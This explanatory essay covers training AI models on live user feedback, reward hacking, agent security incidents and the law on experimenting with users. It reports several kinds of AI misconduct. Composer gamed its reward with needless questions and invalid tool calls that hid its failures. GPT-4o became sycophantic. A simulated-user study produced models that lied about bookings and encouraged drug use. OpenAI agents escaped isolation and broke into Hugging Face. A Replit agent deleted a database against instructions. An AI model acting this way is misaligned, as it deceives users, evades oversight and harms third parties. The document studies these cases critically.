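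In one of their experiments, they trained the same checkpoint on prompts from conversations with either the latest version of the model or older versions. Recent prompts led to 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth than older ones. The model wrote new responses in both cases, so the prompts themselves lose some of their value as the model changes.

### Why live training explores so little

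A model that learns from users can make only one attempt at each request. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, contrasts this with simulated training, where a model might make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. If 15 attempts at a bug fail and one succeeds, the developers know the successful one did something better. With only one failed attempt from a live assistant, they cannot easily tell whether the attempt was poor or the bug was difficult.

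Having only one attempt also makes rare successes harder to find. A repair that the model would write once in a hundred attempts has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts in a container, but only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a single attempt at a customer's bug. Live attempts must also meet a higher minimum standard, because a strange answer is, in Dzhulgakov's words, "a bad user experience".

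Live training also can't begin with a weak model, because people would stop using it and the feedback would end. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model "has to be good already". Cursor first teaches it to reason and use tools in simulation, then refines it on live traffic. Users therefore mostly see responses that the earlier training made likely.

Limits on each update narrow the search further. Meta's penalty keeps the heart-trained model close to its predecessor, and a very large apparent improvement counts as a warning under its win-rate limit. That is sensible after Version 12, but the limit could also flag a real breakthrough. Tests before release could also stop a model partway through learning a better method if its performance has to fall before it rises, as it did for the box-assembling robots described earlier.

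When Meta gives a new version to only a fraction of users, that version also receives fewer of the unusual requests that could show where it is better. These restrictions do not rule out new behaviour, but they all favour changes that work immediately and resemble what the model did before.

### Better choices or new abilities

Training can make a model's good responses more frequent, or it can make possible good responses that the model would almost never have written before. Most of the reported gains from live training look like the first kind. For example, Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and Meta's chatbot became more cheerful. The rise in the share of Composer's edits that users kept could reflect either kind, or both.

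Researchers can test whether training teaches a model new solutions by giving it many attempts at each task. If training only makes known solutions more frequent, the average success rate rises, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds stays about the same. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) applies this test to reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Both rates rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve tasks it could not solve before. Jackson and colleagues report no such test for live training.

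Cursor made Composer 2 by training an open model on a large amount of additional code and then on simulated tasks. The open model scored 36.0 percent on CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions, and Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent. This suggests that Cursor gets its larger improvements before it releases the model to users, although the gain is not directly comparable with the 2.28 percent rise in edits kept, because the two measure different things. Cursor credits the improvement in the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

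At Meta, the clearest new behaviour came from engineers rather than the model's own trials. They enabled the characters to create images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent. In the next version, the model could also add images without being asked, and annotators taught it when an image would improve the conversation. Breadth rose by another 2.1 percent, partly because of other changes, and live tests showed that people used the characters more.

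The published results give no clear example of a live model discovering an unusual and valuable method, but these systems may have found one that nobody noticed. A measure such as hearts or edits kept combines millions of conversations into one number, so a method that few people needed would hardly affect it.

### Asking instead of acting

Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so when an edit looked likely to fail, Composer asked the user a clarifying question instead.

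Cursor hasn't published the exact reward, but a simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user discards it, and a question scores 0. If the user has a 40 percent chance of keeping an edit, the edit scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question is better. If the answer raises the chance to 70 percent, the average rises to 0.4 and the model should make the edit. But if the answer doesn't help, asking another question is still better than making the edit, however many the model has already asked.

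A good engineer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But in this example, asking carries no penalty, however many questions have gone before. If each question reduced the reward by 0.1, three unhelpful ones would reduce it more than attempting the edit. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed for Composer, and that the share of responses with edits would have collapsed if they had left the reward unchanged. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

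Composer also exploited the way Cursor filtered its training data. Composer acts by making tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Both habits would also have reduced exploration. An assistant that asks a question whenever a repair is uncertain never learns which uncertain repairs work. This is the regret from caution described at the start, although nobody had told this assistant to be cautious. Cursor could detect the problem only because its engineers were tracking how often the model made any edits.

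Meta's signals led its chatbot to ask fewer questions, whereas Composer asked too many because it was not penalised for asking. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so models that predict thumbs-ups favour long answers over questions. In the experiment with hearts, both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline because users rarely gave questions a heart.

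### Users who approve of harmful answers

A user can also reward an answer that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI released them together, so the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain.

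The update generally did well in tests on fixed prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

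OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

An experiment with simulated users suggests how much worse this could become if training continued. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on ratings from users played by other language models. These simulated users included some who wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and some who wanted to book a ticket.

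The booking tool always returned an error, which the simulated user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about harmful habits, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval.

The model could also learn to give harmful encouragement selectively. In one version of the experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Those descriptions originally hinted that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this hint. The model trained with 2 percent such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

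Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only partly. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the model still behaved harmfully in the conversations about habits, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

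The researchers used simulated users and designed them to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't measure how common such users are in reality. It does show what training can do if they exist, and even a very small share of a large chatbot's users is many people.

It also shows that limited exploration gives little protection against reward hacking. The training had no special method for finding unusual answers beyond the model's ordinary random variation. The original model almost always behaved well, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A sympathetic answer can become slightly more approving, then encouraging, and each step can earn a better rating than the last. A valuable new repair may have no such intermediate steps, because half of a correct database migration is usually useless. Live training can therefore explore too little to find the repair and still make the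 model much more flattering.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. Cassano says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and use tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

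Jackson and colleagues add, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. But in each of the failures above, the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Composer's failures partly support the argument. Cursor caught the decline in edits while the model was in use and corrected the reward. However, the engineers had to watch a separate measure to find the problem, because the reward itself had led the model to ask questions.

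Meta's users left more hearts, which made the goodbye habit look like a success. The researchers found the habit by reading responses and counting how often the word "bye" appeared. Real use of GPT-4o exposed a fault that tests on fixed prompts had missed, which is consistent with Cursor's argument. But users in the A/B test had approved of the same model, and OpenAI recognised the problem only after completing the release.

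In the simulated bookings, the user gives a good rating at once and would learn the truth only later, perhaps at the airport. By then, the model has trained on the rating. The simulated users who wanted encouragement for a harmful habit might never complain.

Cursor's argument therefore works best when users quickly notice a failure and dislike it, and when enough of them encounter it to affect the company's metrics. Programming often meets these conditions, because code that crashes annoys the person who asked for it. The argument is weaker when faulty code appears to work. If Composer writes a payment page with a security hole and nobody notices, the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success.

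## Incidents in which agents acted on real systems

Cursor and Meta decided in advance which users would receive a new version of a model. In 2025 and 2026, agents also acted on computer systems whose owners had not agreed to any trial, and some developers did not understand what had happened until weeks later.

Only some of these incidents bear directly on learning by trial. During training, the result of an action can change the model's weights, so an unauthorised action is one of the trials from which the model learns. The weights stay fixed during tests and ordinary use. The model can still explore within a session, but an unauthorised action may also be a simple mistake, which is little evidence of the harm that learning by trial can cause.

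### Training runs

ROME is an Alibaba agent that runs code and uses software tools. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a burst of security violations that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, and some of it probed internal networks. Neither activity was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The developers owned the training servers and reported the incident themselves.

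They suggest that repeated reinforcement learning can produce such actions spontaneously. On that account, the incident was part of learning by trial, but whether it was exploration in the strict sense is less clear, because the agent may have been either trying something new or repeating a habit that earlier rewards had strengthened.

A better-documented case began at OpenAI in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training several research models whose agents were supposed to work separately, many without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

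OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to one of these models. During the run, agents searched for hidden files more and more often and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, so the model learned it through trial and error. The agents first caused damage at OpenAI itself, where their activity took down an internal software service on 4 July.

On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI reported the incident and said it had contained it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public account doesn't establish whether the agent was trying something new.

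A failed repair in a container wastes only computing time, provided that the agent can't act outside the container. But if an action outside the container raises an agent's score, reinforcement learning will reinforce it like any other successful action, unless the developers detect it and withhold the reward.

### Evaluations

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what they were capable of. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer.

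Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in messages to one another. Stuck agents began to look for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

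Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. They took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters too, though OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the suit's claim that the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks.

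Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said in August that it found out through an alert from its own security monitoring on 19 July, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed it became aware only after Hugging Face informed it.

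One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

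The agents were exploring, in that they tried unfamiliar actions to find out what they could do. They were learning by trial, but this wasn't training, because nobody was updating the models' weights during the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out its options somewhat cautiously. The agents kept their results in notes and shared their findings, so one agent's trial could change what another did next.

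Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this exploration could not raise their scores. The scores also did not account for the loss to Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Even this independent account therefore depends on a short visit and on access that OpenAI granted.

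On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error in another company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

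Based on the published descriptions, these cases are best classified as errors by fixed models. They don't show how much harm a model does while learning, because nobody was training the models and a configuration error had made the first three cases possible.

Earlier training may still have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic says it is trying to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, and admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A trick that is harmless during training can therefore cause harm months later, when the model is no longer learning, so counting only the harm done during the training run underestimates the total harm from exploration.

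### Ordinary use

The best-known accident with a customer's data happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported publicly that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to change nothing.

Replit's agent told a user that his data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agents use for development from the ones that hold live data.

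A model with fixed weights deleted the database by mistake, rather than in an attempt to learn which actions work. Replit's engineers learned from the mistake and changed the product. The incident is evidence of how much damage an agent can do in ordinary use, and the harm would have been irreversible if there had been no way to restore the data.

### What the pauses cost

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures.

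Some of the burden outlasts the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests, and estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. When an alert signals a serious violation, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the run.

The response also took up engineers' time. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, cites one unnamed source who said that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work in August.

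The September pause was wider, covering the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models and their use inside the company. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says in its lawsuit that it lasted five. They are probably counting from different dates, since OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident and six days after it announced the pause.

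While training was paused, OpenAI did some exploration of its own by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. A successful escape was useful information because OpenAI was running the trials deliberately and watching for the result.

The search missed several weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

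Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests more briefly. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 31 August, Reuters reported that the outside tests had resumed. Most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed by then, except in some high-risk environments.

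Both of OpenAI's pauses ended well before December 2026. On 17 November the company presented two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OKdiario, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, 2026). The conditions under which training resumed may limit exploration for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI barred internet access, so its most advanced models can't learn by trial and error on live websites during the resumed runs.

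### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that a harm is possible. Since July 2026, for example, we have known that agents in a test can break into another company's servers without being told to. The incident reports also establish what followed, such as repairs and pauses, but we can't estimate from them how likely the next run is to go wrong.

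According to the complaint, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The rate of such incidents depends on the number of runs. Eighty in a million runs would be one in 12,500, which would make an incident likely in any large training run. Eighty in a billion would be one in 12.5 million, which would make an incident rare.

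It is also unclear what the 80 cases have in common. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations or on who is liable for the harm. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman told NPR the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, he said, every major AI laboratory has found.

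By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of incidents can't be worked out from the number of organisations, or vice versa, because one incident can affect several organisations and several incidents can affect the same one.

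Both numbers also depend on how thoroughly people search for incidents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. Such a search can raise the count even if agents are behaving better than before. A company that doesn't search may have no incidents to report, so the companies that report the most aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

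Repeated, controlled tests are a better way to estimate a rate. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is the company's own result on one set of tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents used by ordinary customers would behave as the July agents did. The July agents had weaker safeguards, some tasks that may have been impossible, and a very large amount of computing time to keep trying.

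The causes are also difficult to establish. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour before the July breach, but says only that this "may have contributed" to what the agents did.

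## Consent, liability and the law on experimenting with users

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. People who use a website have usually agreed at least to its terms of service, but many don't regard that as permission to experiment on them.

### Facebook in 2012 and Reddit in 2025

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects their friends' posts. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread online. Software hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups had posts hidden at random.

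Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own writing fell by 0.1 percentage points. Those who posted wrote just under 200 words on average that week, so the drop amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. Despite the tiny effect, the study drew a public outcry when it appeared. According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

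Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data-use policy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes how University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments over about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI accounts received 137. Some accounts tailored their arguments to a user's age, gender and politics, which the researchers had inferred from the user's past posts.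 The researchers reported a success rate of 18 percent for these accounts, 17 percent for accounts that didn't tailor their arguments and about 3 percent for people. They must have counted something other than deltas per comment, since 137 out of 1,783 is about 8 percent. They decided not to publish the study.

The accounts posed as doctors, lawyers and, in one case, a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The forum bans undisclosed bots, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after data collection had ended. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project leader but judged the harm minor. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers had not followed the committee's earlier recommendations. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering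 legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Facebook could at least point to a policy that its users had accepted. The Reddit users had no agreement with the university at all.

### Whether people dislike experiments or what the experiments do

One explanation for these reactions is that people dislike being part of any experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found evidence for this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants.

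In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on all the doctors' badges, and others that he put up posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "very appropriate", the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74. Healthcare professionals later gave similar answers.

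Participants also held random comparisons to a stricter standard of consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed written comments, 18 percent of those who read about a random comparison complained that nobody had asked or informed the patients. Fewer than 1 percent made this complaint when every patient got the same untested measure, although nobody had asked those patients either.

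Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that Meyer and colleagues had compared the wrong numbers. Suppose 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30 percent, and so is a peanut dessert, but choosing between the two at random is unacceptable to 60 percent. Those guests object to the random choice only because they can't eat one of the desserts.

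A fair test therefore has to compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like less. Meyer's participants each rated only one version, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings by pairing answers from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less popular options 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario, which they considered flawed. In it, only people who read about the experiment knew that the director had two potentially life-saving measures and was withholding one of them from each patient.

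The same three researchers had run six studies of their own on company policies, reported in *Critical Condition*. People found an experiment acceptable if they found every policy in it acceptable, even when it involved deception or unequal outcomes. If they found one policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, though less than to the policy alone. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept a test of paying staff €5 for going because they accept the payment itself, but they reject a test of fining staff for not going because they reject the fine.

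Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to each rate two options and an experiment comparing them, in one of five scenarios. In four of the scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the option each person liked less. About 24 percent of participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either option. But while 44 percent ranked the experiment worst, 37 percent ranked it best. In a scenario about a walk-in clinic where doctors already prescribed different drugs, 59 percent ranked it best.

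Researchers still disagree about whether people are generally averse to experiments. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven further studies with 5,200 participants and found too little evidence of a general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the one study that repeated the original design had reproduced the effect perfectly, while the other six had changed the scenarios. A reasonable reading is that a sizeable minority dislikes some experiments as such, and that the size of this minority depends heavily on how the experiment is described.

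Both sides would expect people to reject a test that includes an unacceptable option. Simonsohn advises companies to survey users about each option beforehand if they aren't sure users would accept it. This works for an A/B test with two refund policies, but it is much harder when a model makes up new options as it goes along, because the company has no complete list to show users. The participants judged short fictional stories about options that a person had chosen, so their answers are weak evidence of how customers would react to a model that experiments on them.

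### Sharing data and receiving an experimental answer

Permission to use people's data is separate from permission to experiment on them, and the privacy settings of AI products mainly cover the use of data. A user may be happy for a company to learn from her conversations but not want an answer that the model chose partly to see what would happen. Another may enjoy trying unfinished features but want the company to delete the record afterwards.

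Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. It did not train on business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users with personal accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. It would keep users' data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. The change did not apply to its commercial customers. Cursor could train on code, prompts and editing actions unless the user turned on its privacy mode.

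These opt-out switches determine what a company may do with the record of a session. They don't determine which version of the model a user gets, so someone who has refused training can still receive a new checkpoint in an A/B test. If a live system explores, that user risks getting a worse answer like everyone else, but the company can't use her reaction to improve the model.

Refusals also affect what a model can learn. If most law firms and hospitals use business accounts, a provider that trains only on personal accounts gets little data on legal and medical work. It could ask for volunteers, but volunteers may have easier problems or more patience than other users.

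### Company experiments and United States research rules

Researchers at American universities usually need informed consent and approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people. These requirements come mainly from the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations for research that participating federal agencies conduct or pay for. Many universities and journals also apply it to other research, but it generally does not cover a company that experiments on its customers with its own money.

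Two of the Facebook study's three authors were at Cornell, but Cornell's ethics board decided that the study did not fall under its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma explained that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook had no obligation to do so when it collected the data.

An experiment's purpose also affects whether it counts as research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A shop that tests two refund messages to choose one for its own website is probably not doing research by this definition, even if it assigns customers at random. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* uses the broader term "learning activities" for the ways companies study people, only some of which count as human-subjects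 research. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but recommends more control over the test when the topic is sensitive or the method might be deceptive.

Some experiments are regulated no matter who funds them. Federal rules on clinical trials apply to drug and device companies, and Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on human subjects in the state. Ordinary law also applies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, even as part of an experiment.

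### Real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an explicit rule on consent to experiments, but it applies only to a narrow group of systems. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit.

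Before such a test, the company must register it and submit a plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

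Under Article 61, participants must agree freely and in advance. The company has to tell them the purpose and duration of the test, any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Some police uses are exempt, where asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the test.

These conditions allow exploration only where someone can undo the result. A bank could test a new credit model on volunteers if its staff can overturn a bad refusal. But Article 60 covers temporary tests before release. It doesn't require fresh consent each time a product already on sale tries something new, and it doesn't apply to a coding assistant or an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

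Article 5 applies much more widely, because it prohibits certain practices whatever the system is for. A system may not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also may not exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. The prohibition covers techniques that distort behaviour unintentionally as well as those intended to do so.

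A model could learn such a technique from its users, as the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to give harmful encouragement to the few users who rewarded it. The technique may not count as "purposefully" manipulative if the model found it by trial and error and nobody at the company knew. This defence would be weaker under the rule on exploiting vulnerable people, which does not include the word "purposefully".

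### Rules for systems that keep learning

Two further articles of the AI Act deal with high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses everyone from one district. The bank never finds out whether those people would have repaid a loan, so the model's later training data can't correct the mistake. A few exploratory loans might correct it, but the bank would have to be willing to bear the losses.

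Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. A developer can therefore plan for a model to update its weights every month within stated limits on its performance, but describing a strategy that nobody has thought of yet is much harder.

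Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), developers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025.

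### Legal grounds for training on user data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal ground for training on personal data. One such ground is consent. Another is the company's legitimate interest, which applies only if the company needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can justify training an AI model in some cases. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on adult users' public posts. The decision is of limited help to a company that wants to learn from private conversations, where people expect more confidentiality and may mention an illness. Health data need a stronger justification than legitimate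 interest, and people have a right to object when a company relies on it.

Data-protection law can also limit what an experiment does to users. People generally have the right to refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, including explicit consent, require safeguards such as human review. This right would be relevant to a fully automated trial of new loan conditions, but not to a trial of different greetings.

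### Who pays when a product learns to do harm

Under the EU's product liability law of 1985, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that a product probably had no defect when it was first sold. This defence makes little sense for a product that changes every week. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

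Courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on the market if the defect came from a software update or another change under the manufacturer's control. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. An injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the case is too complex to prove by ordinary means, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

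The Directive covers only some of the harms that exploration can cause. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. If a household robot tries a new way of carrying a kettle and burns someone, the manufacturer may have to pay compensation. But if a coding assistant deletes a shop's production database, the shop can't claim under the Directive and has to rely on its contract or other national law.

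Even the start date can be hard to apply. Products that reached the market before it normally stay under the old rules, but according to the preamble, a product that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market when the change happens. An assistant released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules because of what it learned in 2027. The rules are too new for any court to have decided how much learning that would take.

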